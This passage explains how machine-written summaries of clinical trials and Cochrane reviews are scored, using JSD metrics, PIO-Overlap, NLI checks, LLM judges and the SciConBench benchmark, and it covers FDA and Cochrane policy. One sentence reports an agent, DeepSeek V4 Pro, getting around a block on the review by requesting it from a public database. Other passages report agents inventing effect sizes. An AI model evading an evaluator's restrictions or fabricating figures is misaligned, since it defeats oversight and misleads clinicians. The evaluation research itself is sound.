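To compare two findings, a program has to work out what each text reports. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) defined this as a task called Evidence Inference. The program receives the full report of a trial and the names of a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, such as drug A, placebo and readmission. It must decide whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference, and find the passage that supports the answer. Medical doctors annotated more than 10,000 such questions, and *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the collection by a quarter.

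Wallace and colleagues trained two models on these data and used them to score machine-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. Their score, findings-JSD, takes three steps:

1. One model picks out the sentence that states the main finding, in the generated summary and in the Cochrane authors' conclusion.
2. The other model estimates, for each of the two sentences, the probability that it reports a significant difference and the probability that it reports none.
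3. A formula called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the two pairs of probabilities are.

If the reference gets the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the generated summary gets q₁ and q₂, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two, then:

JSD = ½ [p₁ log₂(p₁/m₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/m₂)] + ½ [q₁ log₂(q₁/m₁) + q₂ log₂(q₂/m₂)]

Suppose the model gives the reference (0.9, 0.1), meaning a 0.9 probability that it reports a difference, and gives the generated summary (0.2, 0.8). The averages are 0.55 and 0.45. The first bracket comes to 0.42 and the second to 0.37, so the divergence is 0.40 bits. Identical probabilities would give 0, and complete disagreement would give 1. With (0.8, 0.2) for the generated summary, the divergence would be only 0.01.

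On the 500 summaries that a doctor had rated, a larger divergence went with a lower rating for agreement with the reference. The regression coefficient was −1.30 (95% confidence interval −1.79 to −0.81), so if the divergence is measured in bits, complete disagreement corresponds to a rating about 1.3 points lower on the five-point scale. The relation was statistically significant but weak. The score accounted for 5% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.05), which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.22, compared with roughly 0.06 for ROUGE-L. This was not enough to compare systems. The doctor rated the version with marked-up input clearly above the one it was built on (3.46 against 2.92, p of about 0.001), but their findings-JSD scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.40).

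Findings-JSD also misses reversals in the direction of an effect, because Wallace and colleagues merged "significantly increased" and "significantly decreased" into one category, "significant difference". If the reference says that drug A significantly reduced readmission and the generated summary says that it significantly increased readmission, both texts get probabilities near (1, 0), so the divergence is close to zero and the summary gets a nearly perfect score. Findings-JSD would probably catch the theophylline error, where an effect became no effect, but not the varenicline one, where the model reported a lack of effect for the wrong outcome.

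A later version, Delta-EI, compares the direction of effect for each treatment and outcome pair and adds up the divergences. The organisers of the public contest in summarising Cochrane reviews used it on their leaderboard alongside ROUGE. Wang and colleagues then compared Delta-EI and a second score, PIO-Overlap, with human ratings of 597 summaries from that contest. The table gives the correlations.

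| Automatic score | Direction | PIO | Fluency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-EI (lower is better) | −0.060 | −0.080 | 0.066 | −0.054 |
| PIO-Overlap (higher is better) | 0.033 | 0.358 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

Delta-EI's correlation with direction has the right sign, but at −0.06 across 597 summaries it is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues still see some promise in the metric, because summaries with the right direction were slightly more likely to have a low score. It failed badly at picking the best system, ranking ITTC-2 first of the six when ITTC-2 was last on direction.

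One likely reason is that the Evidence Inference labels suit single trials, where the result on an outcome is always an increase, a decrease or no significant difference. Many Cochrane reviews conclude that there is too little evidence to tell. The classifier has no label for that and has to choose one of the others, probably "no significant difference", so it would treat "there is insufficient evidence on drug A" the same as "drug A makes no difference". This matters a great deal for systems that wrote "insufficient evidence" in up to two-thirds of their summaries.

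### Matching patients, treatments and outcomes

PIO-Overlap checks whether two summaries cover the same populations, interventions and outcomes, but not whether they report the same result. A model trained on annotated trial abstracts labels every phrase that names one of these. The score is the share of the reference's labelled phrases that have a match in the generated summary. Two phrases match if they have the same label and one contains the other.

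Suppose the reference is "Drug A did not significantly reduce readmission in adults with heart failure". The model would mark "Drug A", "readmission" and "adults with heart failure". The table shows how two generated summaries would score.

| Generated summary | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug A significantly reduced readmission and deaths in adults with heart failure" | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| "Among heart failure patients, drug A did not significantly cut returns to hospital" | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

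The false summary scores 1.00 because the verb doesn't affect the score. The invented claim about deaths doesn't lower it either, because only the reference's phrases count. The true summary loses two matches because of harmless rewording.

PIO-Overlap was the only score in the test that measured what its name suggests. Its correlation with the raters' judgement of PIO agreement was 0.358, far above ROUGE's −0.010, and it ranked the six systems on PIO in the same order as the raters, except for two neighbouring systems that were swapped. Its correlation for direction was only 0.033, so it can show that a summary is about the right trial but not whether the summary reports the trial correctly.

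### Support, contradiction and questions

Both of these scores need a human-written conclusion for comparison, but a natural language inference (NLI) model can check a statement against the trial itself. It estimates how likely it is that the source supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. *NLI4CT* (2023) tests this skill by having models judge statements against clinical trial reports. To check a whole summary, a program typically scores each sentence against the source and averages the results.

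Trials are hard for such models to interpret. In the invented trial of drug A, the confidence interval for the difference in readmission just reaches no effect. To reject "Drug A significantly reduced readmission", the model has to notice this and know what it means. *NLI4CT* stresses that trial statements depend on specialist terms and require many kinds of inference that rarely repeat, and it attributes its results to models' difficulty in generalising across them. Averaging scores across sentences is also a problem, because three well-supported sentences about the patients and methods can make up for a false one about the result.

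Other checks have one model write questions that the summary answers and a second model answer them from the source. The score is the share of answers that match. This works for plain facts such as the number of patients, but for a trial's result it depends heavily on the questions. If a summary falsely says that drug A significantly reduced readmission, one natural question is "What did drug A significantly reduce?". The source discusses a reduction in readmission, so the second model may well answer "readmission", and the false claim passes because it is built into the question. The question "Did drug A significantly reduce readmission?" would have exposed the error.

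*FactPICO* compared existing factuality checks, and new ones based on language models, with expert ratings of plain-language trial summaries, and found that the checks agreed poorly with the experts on individual summaries. This was partly because the experts rated each PICO element and result separately, while many of the checks give one score for the whole text. The researchers also tested the language models mostly without showing them any expert ratings, because a patient using a chatbot wouldn't have any, so better instructions might have improved the agreement.

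In Williams's later test, the NLI scores did not track unsupported claims. *Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023), a review of 40 articles, describes a test on long summaries of hospital stays in which automatic metrics correlated well with people's ratings overall. The metrics did poorly, however, on errors that take clinical knowledge to spot, such as wrong or missing facts, and these errors matter most in a trial summary.

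### Language models as judges

The simplest alternative is to give a large language model the source, the summary and instructions for grading. This LLM judge can read a confidence interval and recognise a paraphrase, and it costs very little. How well it replaces a clinician depends on what it grades.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions that models give on patients' cases, reviews recent comparisons of AI judges with human raters. One study found high agreement on clinical summaries, a fairly constrained task. In another, ratings by more than 400 physicians on real cases differed substantially from those of AI judges. A third compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, and even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. *AI Consilium* concludes that researchers should validate a judge separately for each criterion. Hsu and colleagues'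 results support this, since their GPT-4 judge agreed with the experts far better on coverage than on coherence.

Model judges do better on narrow questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models voted on whether summaries of hospital stays contained particular facts. Their verdict agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92), compared with 0.67 for a single physician. On summaries from a second system, the kappa was 0.75. The panel did much better than any single member, and a cheaper panel of three models was also no worse than a single physician by the researchers' test. But a judge that can tell whether a fact is present may still be poor at deciding whether a conclusion weighs four conflicting trials sensibly.

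It also matters which models wrote the text used to validate the judge. To test their panel of three judge models, Ha and colleagues had nine annotators with medical backgrounds grade conclusions of meta-analyses, with three annotators for each conclusion. Because of cost, they did this only for conclusions written by Google's open model Gemma and its medical version. Agreement between the panel and the annotators on those conclusions wouldn't guarantee agreement on a system that writes longer or more hedged ones.

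### Judging one fact at a time

If judges do best on narrow questions, a good design breaks a conclusion into many of them. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, do this on a large scale. Their benchmark, SciConBench, held 9,214 questions in October 2026 and grows every month. Each comes from a Cochrane review. A model turns the review's stated objective into a question, and the authors' conclusions serve as the reference. The system under test writes a one-paragraph answer, which a pipeline of language models then reduces to atomic facts:

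1. Split each sentence into statements that contain one piece of information.
2. Replace words such as "it" or "this treatment" with what they refer to.
3. Add any comparison or condition that the statement needs to make sense alone.
4. Drop statements that don't help to answer the question.
5. Remove duplicates.

"Compared with placebo, it probably lowers readmission but causes more dizziness" would become "Drug A probably lowers readmission compared with placebo" and "Drug A causes more dizziness than placebo".

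Two doctors checked 469 facts extracted from 200 sentences and found 96% faithful to the source sentence. In one failure, the sentence said that "some studies" had noted less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin, but the extracted fact stated a general association. Another extracted fact kept a possible rise in lymphoma risk but omitted the hazard ratio of 2.64 and its very wide interval (0.93 to 7.51). The pipeline therefore sometimes makes the same kinds of errors it is meant to detect, and a judge may then attribute them to the system being tested.

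The judge, a small model called GPT-5.4 mini, labels each fact from the generated answer as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it, or neither. Xie, Schenck and colleagues make the same distinction between errors that contradict a source and statements that can't be confirmed or refuted from it. Jung and colleagues' instructions also count claims that overstate the review or generalise beyond it as "contradicted", which is a strength for trial summaries. For example, a fact worded as "reduces" can count as a contradiction if the review's wording is "may reduce".

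Two formulas turn the labels into scores:

precision = (supported facts / all facts) × (1 − contradicted facts / all facts)

recall = reference facts that the answer supports / all reference facts

F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as in ROUGE. Suppose an answer has 10 facts, of which the review supports 6, contradicts 1 and doesn't address 3. Its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the authors' conclusion also has 10 facts and the answer covers 5 of them, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.52.

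This improves on counting words. Deleting "no" from the reference for the oxcarbazepine trial left its ROUGE-1 at 0.97, but its precision under this check is zero because every fact extracted from the altered sentence is contradicted.

### A reversed result costs as much as a slip

Within a longer answer, every fact counts the same. The contradicted fact in the 10-fact example might be "Drug A increases readmission", when the review found a decrease, or "The trials lasted five months", when they lasted six. Precision is 0.54 in both cases, although only the first error could harm patients. An answer with 6 supported facts and two errors like the second would get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is lower than the score of the answer that reverses the main result.

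The penalty is smaller still in a longer answer. If the answer had 30 facts, 18 of them supported and only the main result reversed, its precision would be 0.6 × 29/30 = 0.58. Counting facts has the same weakness as ROUGE's word matching, though in a much milder form.

Researchers could weight facts by importance. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, describe schemes that award and deduct points according to the importance of each question, as some medical exams do. Choosing the weights is difficult, but less so for a summary of one trial, because the trial's researchers named the primary outcome in advance. An evaluator could separately report how often a system gets the direction of that outcome right. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an error matters most when it changes a decision, and that their scores do not capture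 this.

### Agreement with doctors

To test the judge, two doctors labelled 129 facts for correctness and 119 for coverage, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Pair | Correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A and doctor B | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Doctor A and the judge | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Doctor B and the judge | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The judge agrees with each doctor about as well as the doctors agree with each other. It takes about two seconds per fact, while a doctor took six minutes, and this study has hundreds of thousands of facts, too many to label by hand.

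The figures are still less reassuring than they look. The doctors agreed on only 69% of the correctness labels, so matching a doctor is not a demanding standard. Jung and colleagues tried three models with many combinations of prompts and settings and reported the best one on the same facts they had used to choose it, which probably inflates its score a little. The settings mattered a lot. Letting the judge reason at length before answering lowered its score against the settled labels from 0.84 to 0.71. Only 19 of the 129 facts were contradictions, the most important label, so there is little evidence on how well the judge recognises them.

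When the judge was wrong, it tended to be too strict. One fact was that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis, while the review said that they don't help with the common cold or with persistent purulent rhinitis. Both doctors considered this support, but the judge labelled the fact unsupported because the terms differed. The doctors could also consult the whole review, while the judge received only its abstract and plain-language summary, because full reviews are often behind a paywall. The judge could therefore label a true fact from the body of the review unsupported.

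### What current systems score

Jung and colleagues, like Gumus, tested agents both with access to the Cochrane review and with it blocked. The block covered Cochrane's site, pages that named Cochrane or the review, and search results from after the review's publication. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, got around the block by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the article from a public database. The researchers then blocked that method too.

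| System | Review reachable? | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no web search | No | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.332 | 77.2% |
| o3-deep-research | Yes | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 | 55.2% |
| o3-deep-research | No | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 73.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (newer reviews) | No | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (newer reviews) | No | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 | – |
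| Google AI Overview | Yes | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | Yes | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |
| OpenEvidence | Yes | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |

With the review blocked, the best of the original systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached an F1 of 0.337. That is not measurably better than GPT-5.1's score from memory, because the test can't reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.037. Searching for trials and weighing them therefore gave no measurable advantage over what a strong model had already learned.

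Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the September 2026 round, and the next model scored 0.324. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones, because that round used 185 reviews published from July 2025 onwards and the original test used 268. Systems can reach a middling F1 with very different precision and recall. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the round and the lowest precision.

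To estimate the maximum score, the researchers submitted the original conclusions of 100 of the reviews as answers. These scored 0.95, so the pipeline lowers scores only slightly. A doctor writing a new conclusion might score well below 0.95, because different experts would surely choose different facts. Nobody has measured what an independent expert would score.

OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, performed best in the audit of products that people already use, but 50.8% of its answers contradicted the review at least once, even though it could access the review. That share depends strongly on answer length. The judge labelled 3.0% of OpenEvidence's 7,584 facts as contradicted, and an answer has close to 30 facts. If contradictions fell at random, about 60% of such answers (1 − 0.97³⁰) would contain at least one. Google AI Overview contradicted the review in 5.5% of its facts, nearly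 twice the rate, but its answers are shorter, so the share of its answers with a contradiction is only slightly higher.

The judge's own errors add up in the same way. If it wrongly called only 2% of facts contradicted, it would flag about 45% of 30-fact answers that contained no contradiction. The validation set is too small to rule out that error rate. It had about 110 facts that the doctors had not labelled contradicted, and even a judge that made no such mistake on 110 facts could have a true error rate of nearly 3%. The 50.8% therefore doesn't measure how often OpenEvidence misleads doctors. The 3.0% is more useful, but a doctor would still need to read a sample of the flagged facts to check it.

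### The errors behind the scores

Jung and colleagues read 30 generated conclusions and found three common problems: a wrong direction of effect, a wrong level of certainty, and answers too general to report separate outcomes. For example, Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, reduces cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with low to very low certainty.

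Their example of a wrong direction is less clear. On bleeding within the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery from early open surgery. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Both statements could be true, because the generated sentence is about early open surgery and the review's conclusion covers clot removal in general. A reader who wanted to know whether surgery helps would still get the wrong impression.

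The researchers also examined 20 logs of agents at work. Eighteen showed errors in drawing the conclusion, and six in finding or choosing studies. Some agents had the Cochrane review open and still turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment works. Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the pages they had retrieved. The proportions are rough with only 20 logs, but the difference suggests that better search alone won't fix these summaries.

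### Is a Cochrane review the whole truth?

All of these scores treat one review as the truth. Jung and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that Cochrane reviews are widely regarded as the gold standard and that, in earlier research, only a small portion of updated reviews changed their conclusions. But reviews of the same question by different teams sometimes conflict, and an answer that draws on a trial published after the review's last search could lose points even if it is more accurate than the review.

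A larger problem is that a fact labelled "unsupported" may still be true. The label covers anything the review's abstract doesn't address, including correct background, true facts from other research and statements from the body of the review. GPT-5.1, answering from memory, produced 47 facts per answer, while the authors' conclusions contain about 10. No abstract could support all of them, and the judge labelled 59% unsupported but only 4% contradicted. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns of the same effect in summaries of doctors' notes, where a judge that treats every claim not tied to the notes as an invention will flag legitimate medical inference and inflate the error rate.

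OpenEvidence's results show how large this effect could be. The review supported 59.8% of the tool's facts, contradicted 3.0% and left 37.2% open. If every open fact were false, its precision of 0.58 would be too high. If they were all true and the formula counted them as true, precision would be 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94. Only a doctor who checked a sample of the open facts against other sources could say where the true value lies between these extremes.

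The objection is much weaker for summaries of a single trial, which should be judged by whether the source supports them. The same method would measure their factual correctness directly if it used the full trial report instead of the Cochrane abstract.

The objection also doesn't excuse low recall. OpenEvidence covered only 51.7% of the facts in the authors' conclusions, which contain the points the reviewers thought worth putting in a single paragraph. Some of the missing facts will be minor, such as a call for longer trials, but others will be harms or qualifiers such as "may".

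## Using generated conclusions in clinical decisions

A doctor is discharging a 79-year-old man after treatment for heart failure and asks a search tool about drug A. The tool returns the false conclusion from the rating example, that the drug significantly reduced readmission and was well tolerated. The doctor prescribes the drug without mentioning dizziness, and a week later the patient falls on the stairs.

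The invented trial's results don't make it wrong to prescribe drug A. If doctors gave the drug to 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 60 more would feel dizzy, and anywhere from 102 fewer to 2 more could be readmitted within six months. Some patients would accept those odds, but a doctor who has read only the generated sentence has no reason to offer them the choice.

Mistakes in the opposite direction are harder to spot. A doctor who reads that theophylline "did not improve" an irregular heartbeat may leave the patient untreated, and nobody finds out whether the drug would have worked.

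### Who reads the conclusion, and what they can check

Doctors encounter generated conclusions in newsletters such as *Trial Files* and in search tools such as OpenEvidence, whose answers covered only about half of the Cochrane authors' main points. Most doctors can read a trial's abstract in a minute or two, which is usually enough to catch a reversed result but not spin by the trial's authors. The full report takes longer to read and may be behind a paywall. Patients can open the same pages, but few can interpret a confidence interval that just reaches the value for no effect.

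A newsletter also makes mistakes harder to catch. If 500 doctors read the same wrong summary, they all make the same mistake, so their colleagues are less likely to correct them than if each had read the trial and some had misread it in different ways. The editor therefore does far more good by spending fifteen minutes checking a summary than any one subscriber would.

### Do readers notice?

*LLM or Human?* tested whether readers can tell who wrote a summary, which should be easier than telling whether it is true. The 69 readers had training in machine learning, and most had doctorates. They read abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the original, one that the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the paper, and the original edited by the same model. About half of the readers had to guess which version they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with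 the third expected from random guessing. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written alone, they recognised 3 and took 20 for purely human work.

They were still moderately confident, and they relied on poor clues. One reader credited a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". Another decided that a human abstract was machine-written because it gave no results. A third took numbers as a sign of a human author and happened to be right. That clue would be dangerous for trial summaries, because current models readily produce numbers, including invented ones.

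The other readers knew who had written each version. The table gives the average trust in each, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Version | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |

*LLM or Human?* concludes that readers were neutral when they didn't know the source and trusting when they did, even for abstracts that the model had written alone. But average trust in those abstracts was almost the same whether or not readers knew the source. One average is statistically different from zero and the other isn't, which is no evidence that they differ from each other. The figures do suggest that knowing the source raised trust in the versions with a human author. Other experiments that the paper reviews found that disclosing the use of AI lowered trust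 in the people and organisations that used it. Whether it raises or lowers trust, a "written by AI" label affects how readers feel about the whole text and doesn't help them find the wrong sentence.

The study's subject is somewhat removed from medicine, and nobody planted errors in the abstracts. It cites an earlier experiment that is closer, in which ChatGPT wrote medical abstracts from only the titles and the journals' style. ChatGPT must therefore have made up the results, yet reviewers still misjudged a substantial fraction of the abstracts.

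None of these experiments tested whether a wrong summary changes how a doctor treats a patient. Boutron's trial of spun abstracts, which comes closer, found that clinicians rated treatments slightly higher after reading the spun versions. In practice, doctors also work under time pressure, and people tend to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions (automation bias).

### The FDA's condition: a basis that doctors can review

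US law deals with automation bias indirectly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps doctors to choose a treatment can count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some of this software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version only three weeks old, and the FDA lists it as final. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

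1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

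A tool that summarises trials for doctors would usually meet the first two. The third excludes tools for patients and caregivers, so software that gives them recommendations counts as a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some of it.

The fourth criterion matters most here. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The output should also point out gaps, such as missing information about the patient. In one FDA example close to trial summarisation, the software searches a database of clinical studies to rank cancer drugs for a patient. To meet the criterion, it identifies the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and briefly describes the strength of each by giving the number of patients, the outcome measures, whether treatment was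 randomly assigned, and the comparison. A sentence about drug A with a link to the abstract would not meet that standard.

Tools for urgent decisions fail the fourth criterion because doctors are unlikely to have time to review anything. A tool that tells an emergency team whether to give a clot-dissolving drug would therefore still be a device. This holds even though the early January version had dropped most of the wording under which urgent uses automatically failed the third criterion as well, according to the National Law Review.

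The guidance offers limited protection against false conclusions. It is not binding, and it concerns what a maker intends the software to do. A doctor who pastes an abstract into a general chatbot may be using it in a way its maker did not intend. More importantly, the criterion requires only that a doctor *can* review the basis, so a tool can satisfy it by providing links even if nobody opens them.

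### What Cochrane and its partners ask of review authors

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, all of which publish systematic reviews. Four journals published it simultaneously in autumn 2025. It supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. According to slides from the National Academies, RAISE began with an online survey that received 164 responses, had a first version in September 2024, and became a collection of three papers in summer 2025.

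The statement allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. The authors remain responsible for the whole review, and the statement requires human oversight. They must also declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". These uses include extracting data, grading certainty, drafting text that summarises the overall strength of the evidence, and writing plain-language summaries, so authors must declare a generated conclusion. They generally don't need to declare AI used to correct spelling or grammar. A declaration should name the tool, its version and the date of use, and explain how the authors checked its output.

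The third RAISE paper, in its March 2026 version, sorts AI tools by task. Cochrane reproduces its five categories, which run from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". In the "human verification required" category, a person typically has to read the whole output and correct it where necessary. Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that the current recommendation for every tool based on a large language model is to "proceed with mitigations". A team must either have people verify the output or test the tool within the review.

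Nobody has agreed on how accurate such a tool has to be, as Flemyng acknowledges. Cochrane is trying out some limits in a study known as CESAR, which compares AI tools with the usual methods on roughly 15 review updates. The study drops a tool if, at an interim analysis, it:

- finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies when screening;
- finds fewer than 92% of the data items when extracting; or
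- makes major errors in more than 3% of the extracted data.

Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and expected results in late 2026. The limits cover screening, extraction and ease of use, but not the writing of conclusions, where the agents in Jung and colleagues' benchmark made errors most often.

Canada's Drug Agency also encourages AI only where it is appropriate and valuable, according to a statement described in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study. Cochrane reported in September 2026 that its Bias Methods Group was helping to add guidance on AI tools to PRISMA, the reporting standard for systematic reviews.

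All these rules bind, or at least advise, the people who write reviews, and the FDA's guidance addresses the people who make software. Neither addresses the doctor who reads a generated conclusion that no review team has checked, and who must therefore check it personally.

### A check before use

The rereading step in Ahuja and colleagues' extraction system works out its own answer before comparing it with the value under test because, they explain, a number can appear on the right page and still be the answer to a different question. Doctors can check generated summaries the same way. A doctor who searches the trial report for the summary's own words will probably find them somewhere, even if the summary is wrong. It is better to find the primary outcome first, note the result in each group, and only then return to the generated sentence.

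| Compare | Where to look in the full report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The outcome that the methods section or the trial registry names as primary | The authors of a disappointing trial may lead with a better result, and a summary will follow them |
| Direction | The counts or averages for each group | One word can reverse the finding |
| Population and comparison | The eligibility criteria and the description of the control group | Models often drop limits such as age, dose or "compared with placebo" |
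| Numbers | The rates in both groups, with the confidence interval | A relative reduction alone can make a small benefit look large |
| Certainty | The interval again or, for a systematic review, the GRADE ratings | "May reduce" easily turns into "reduces" |
| Harms | The table of side effects | A summary contains no trace of what it leaves out |

The outcome comes first because the reader can't interpret the direction of an effect without knowing which outcome it refers to. For a conclusion drawn from several trials, the reader should also check that it includes the largest ones, as the drug B example showed. A doctor with only two minutes should check the primary outcome and its confidence interval.

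Checking is much faster when each claim links to the passage behind it, and a doctor choosing between two tools should prefer the one that has these links. Ahuja and colleagues' system also highlights each value on its source page. For 73% of numeric values, the highlighted area contained every number in the value, and for another 9% it contained some of them. The rest did not appear on the cited page. Such a value can still be correct, for instance if the system calculated a percentage from two counts, but the reader then needs to see the arithmetic.

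A missing link is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an error. When Ahuja and colleagues discarded every value that the second reading could not reproduce, 53% of those values were correct. Links also run only from the summary to the report, so to find an omitted harm, the reader has to start with the report's results and check whether the summary includes them.

A hospital choosing a tool for its staff should also test it separately on trials with null results, a check that an individual doctor can't do. Suppose it tests 100 summaries, 75 of trials that found an effect and 25 of trials that didn't. If the tool gets all 75 right and misstates 5 of the 25, its overall accuracy is 95%, but it is wrong about one null trial in five. Each of those mistakes could put patients on a drug with no proven benefit. Null trials are also the ones whose authors are most tempted to spin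 the results. The testers should count both summaries that claim a benefit the trial didn't find and summaries that claim a treatment makes no difference when the trial was too small to tell.

### Illustration 1: how much a clean test proves

This calculation and the next are illustrations with invented figures. Suppose a hospital checks 100 randomly chosen summaries against the full reports and finds no errors. If the tool's true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

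p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Summaries checked, no errors found | True error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A test of 100 summaries with no errors therefore only just meets the 3% limit that Cochrane's study sets for major errors in extracted data. A single error among the 100 raises the upper limit on the true error rate to about 4.7%. If the hospital then generates 5,000 summaries a year, an error rate of 3% would mean 150 wrong ones, and 1% would mean 50. The first row applies to the null trials in the example above. If the tool had got all 25 right, its true error rate on such trials could still have been 11%.

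The formula assumes that the checker never misses an error. A checker who catches only four errors in five could find none in 100 summaries from a tool with a true error rate of 3.7%. The formula also assumes that the test summaries resemble those the hospital will actually use. If the hospital adopts a new version of the model or moves from cancer trials to psychiatry, that assumption no longer holds and the hospital has to test again.

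### Illustration 2: what a screen lets through

Few hospitals can check every summary by hand, so they might use an automatic screen to pick out suspicious ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and the screen flags 80% of the wrong ones and 15% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Passed | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

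People have to review 215 of the 1,000 summaries. Among the 785 that pass without human review, 20 contain errors, or 2.5%, which is a quarter of the original error rate. If each review takes 15 minutes, the work takes about 54 hours instead of the 250 needed to check all 1,000.

The figures for the screen are optimistic, however. In Ahuja and colleagues' system, the values sent to a reviewer contained only 40% of the errors, and about a quarter of those values were wrong, compared with 37% here. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the errors in the flagged pile, another 16 get through, leaving 36 wrong summaries.

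If a better tool produced only 20 wrong summaries in 1,000, the same screen would flag 163, of which 16 would be wrong. Reviewers who find no error in nine out of ten flagged summaries may stop looking carefully.

The 20 errors that pass are also unlikely to be a random selection, because a screen that compares each summary with the abstract will pass summaries that repeat the abstract's own spin. Doctors may be less likely to check a summary themselves if it is labelled "passed". The screen would still be worth having unless doctors had been catching four in five errors unaided and stopped checking altogether once it was introduced.

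### When the alternative is worse

Doctors seldom have a perfect conclusion to use instead of a generated one. A systematic review typically takes more than a year to produce, according to earlier research that Ahuja and colleagues cite, and many questions have no review or only an old one. Publishers are trying to shorten the delay with "living" reviews, which their authors update as new trials appear, and Cochrane added the first chapter on them to its handbook in November 2026. Until a question has such a review, the alternatives to a generated conclusion are a single trial's abstract, a colleague's opinion or the doctor's memory.

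Human summaries also contain errors. Flemyng and colleagues estimate a 13% risk that a single person screening abstracts will wrongly exclude a relevant study, and suggest using AI as a second screener to reduce it. Ahuja and colleagues cite reports of error rates of up to 50% when people extract data from trials. It would be inconsistent to reject a tool for a 3% error rate and then rely on work that nobody has tested.

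This argument is strong for extraction and screening, where a tool and a person do the same job and one can check the other, but it is weaker for conclusions. A model that summarises an abstract inherits the authors' spin and may add its own mistakes. A generated paragraph may also lack the named authors who must answer for a published review and the tables that let a reader trace its conclusions back to the trials.

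How much checking a conclusion needs depends on what the doctor will do with it. Using summaries to decide which of 40 new trials to read is low-risk, because the doctor will then read the reports that matter. Similarly, the RAISE table rates AI agents as acceptable for an early look at the literature but not for the formal search. A generated sentence needs the full check if the doctor will use it to choose a dose or stop a drug.

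Even this kind of triage can make a doctor miss a real effect, because a doctor who reads a summary that wrongly reports no effect never opens the report. An exaggerated benefit is less serious, since the doctor opens the report, sees the real result and loses only ten minutes. Anyone who sorts trials this way should occasionally read a few of the rejected reports, including any large trial on a question that comes up often in their practice.
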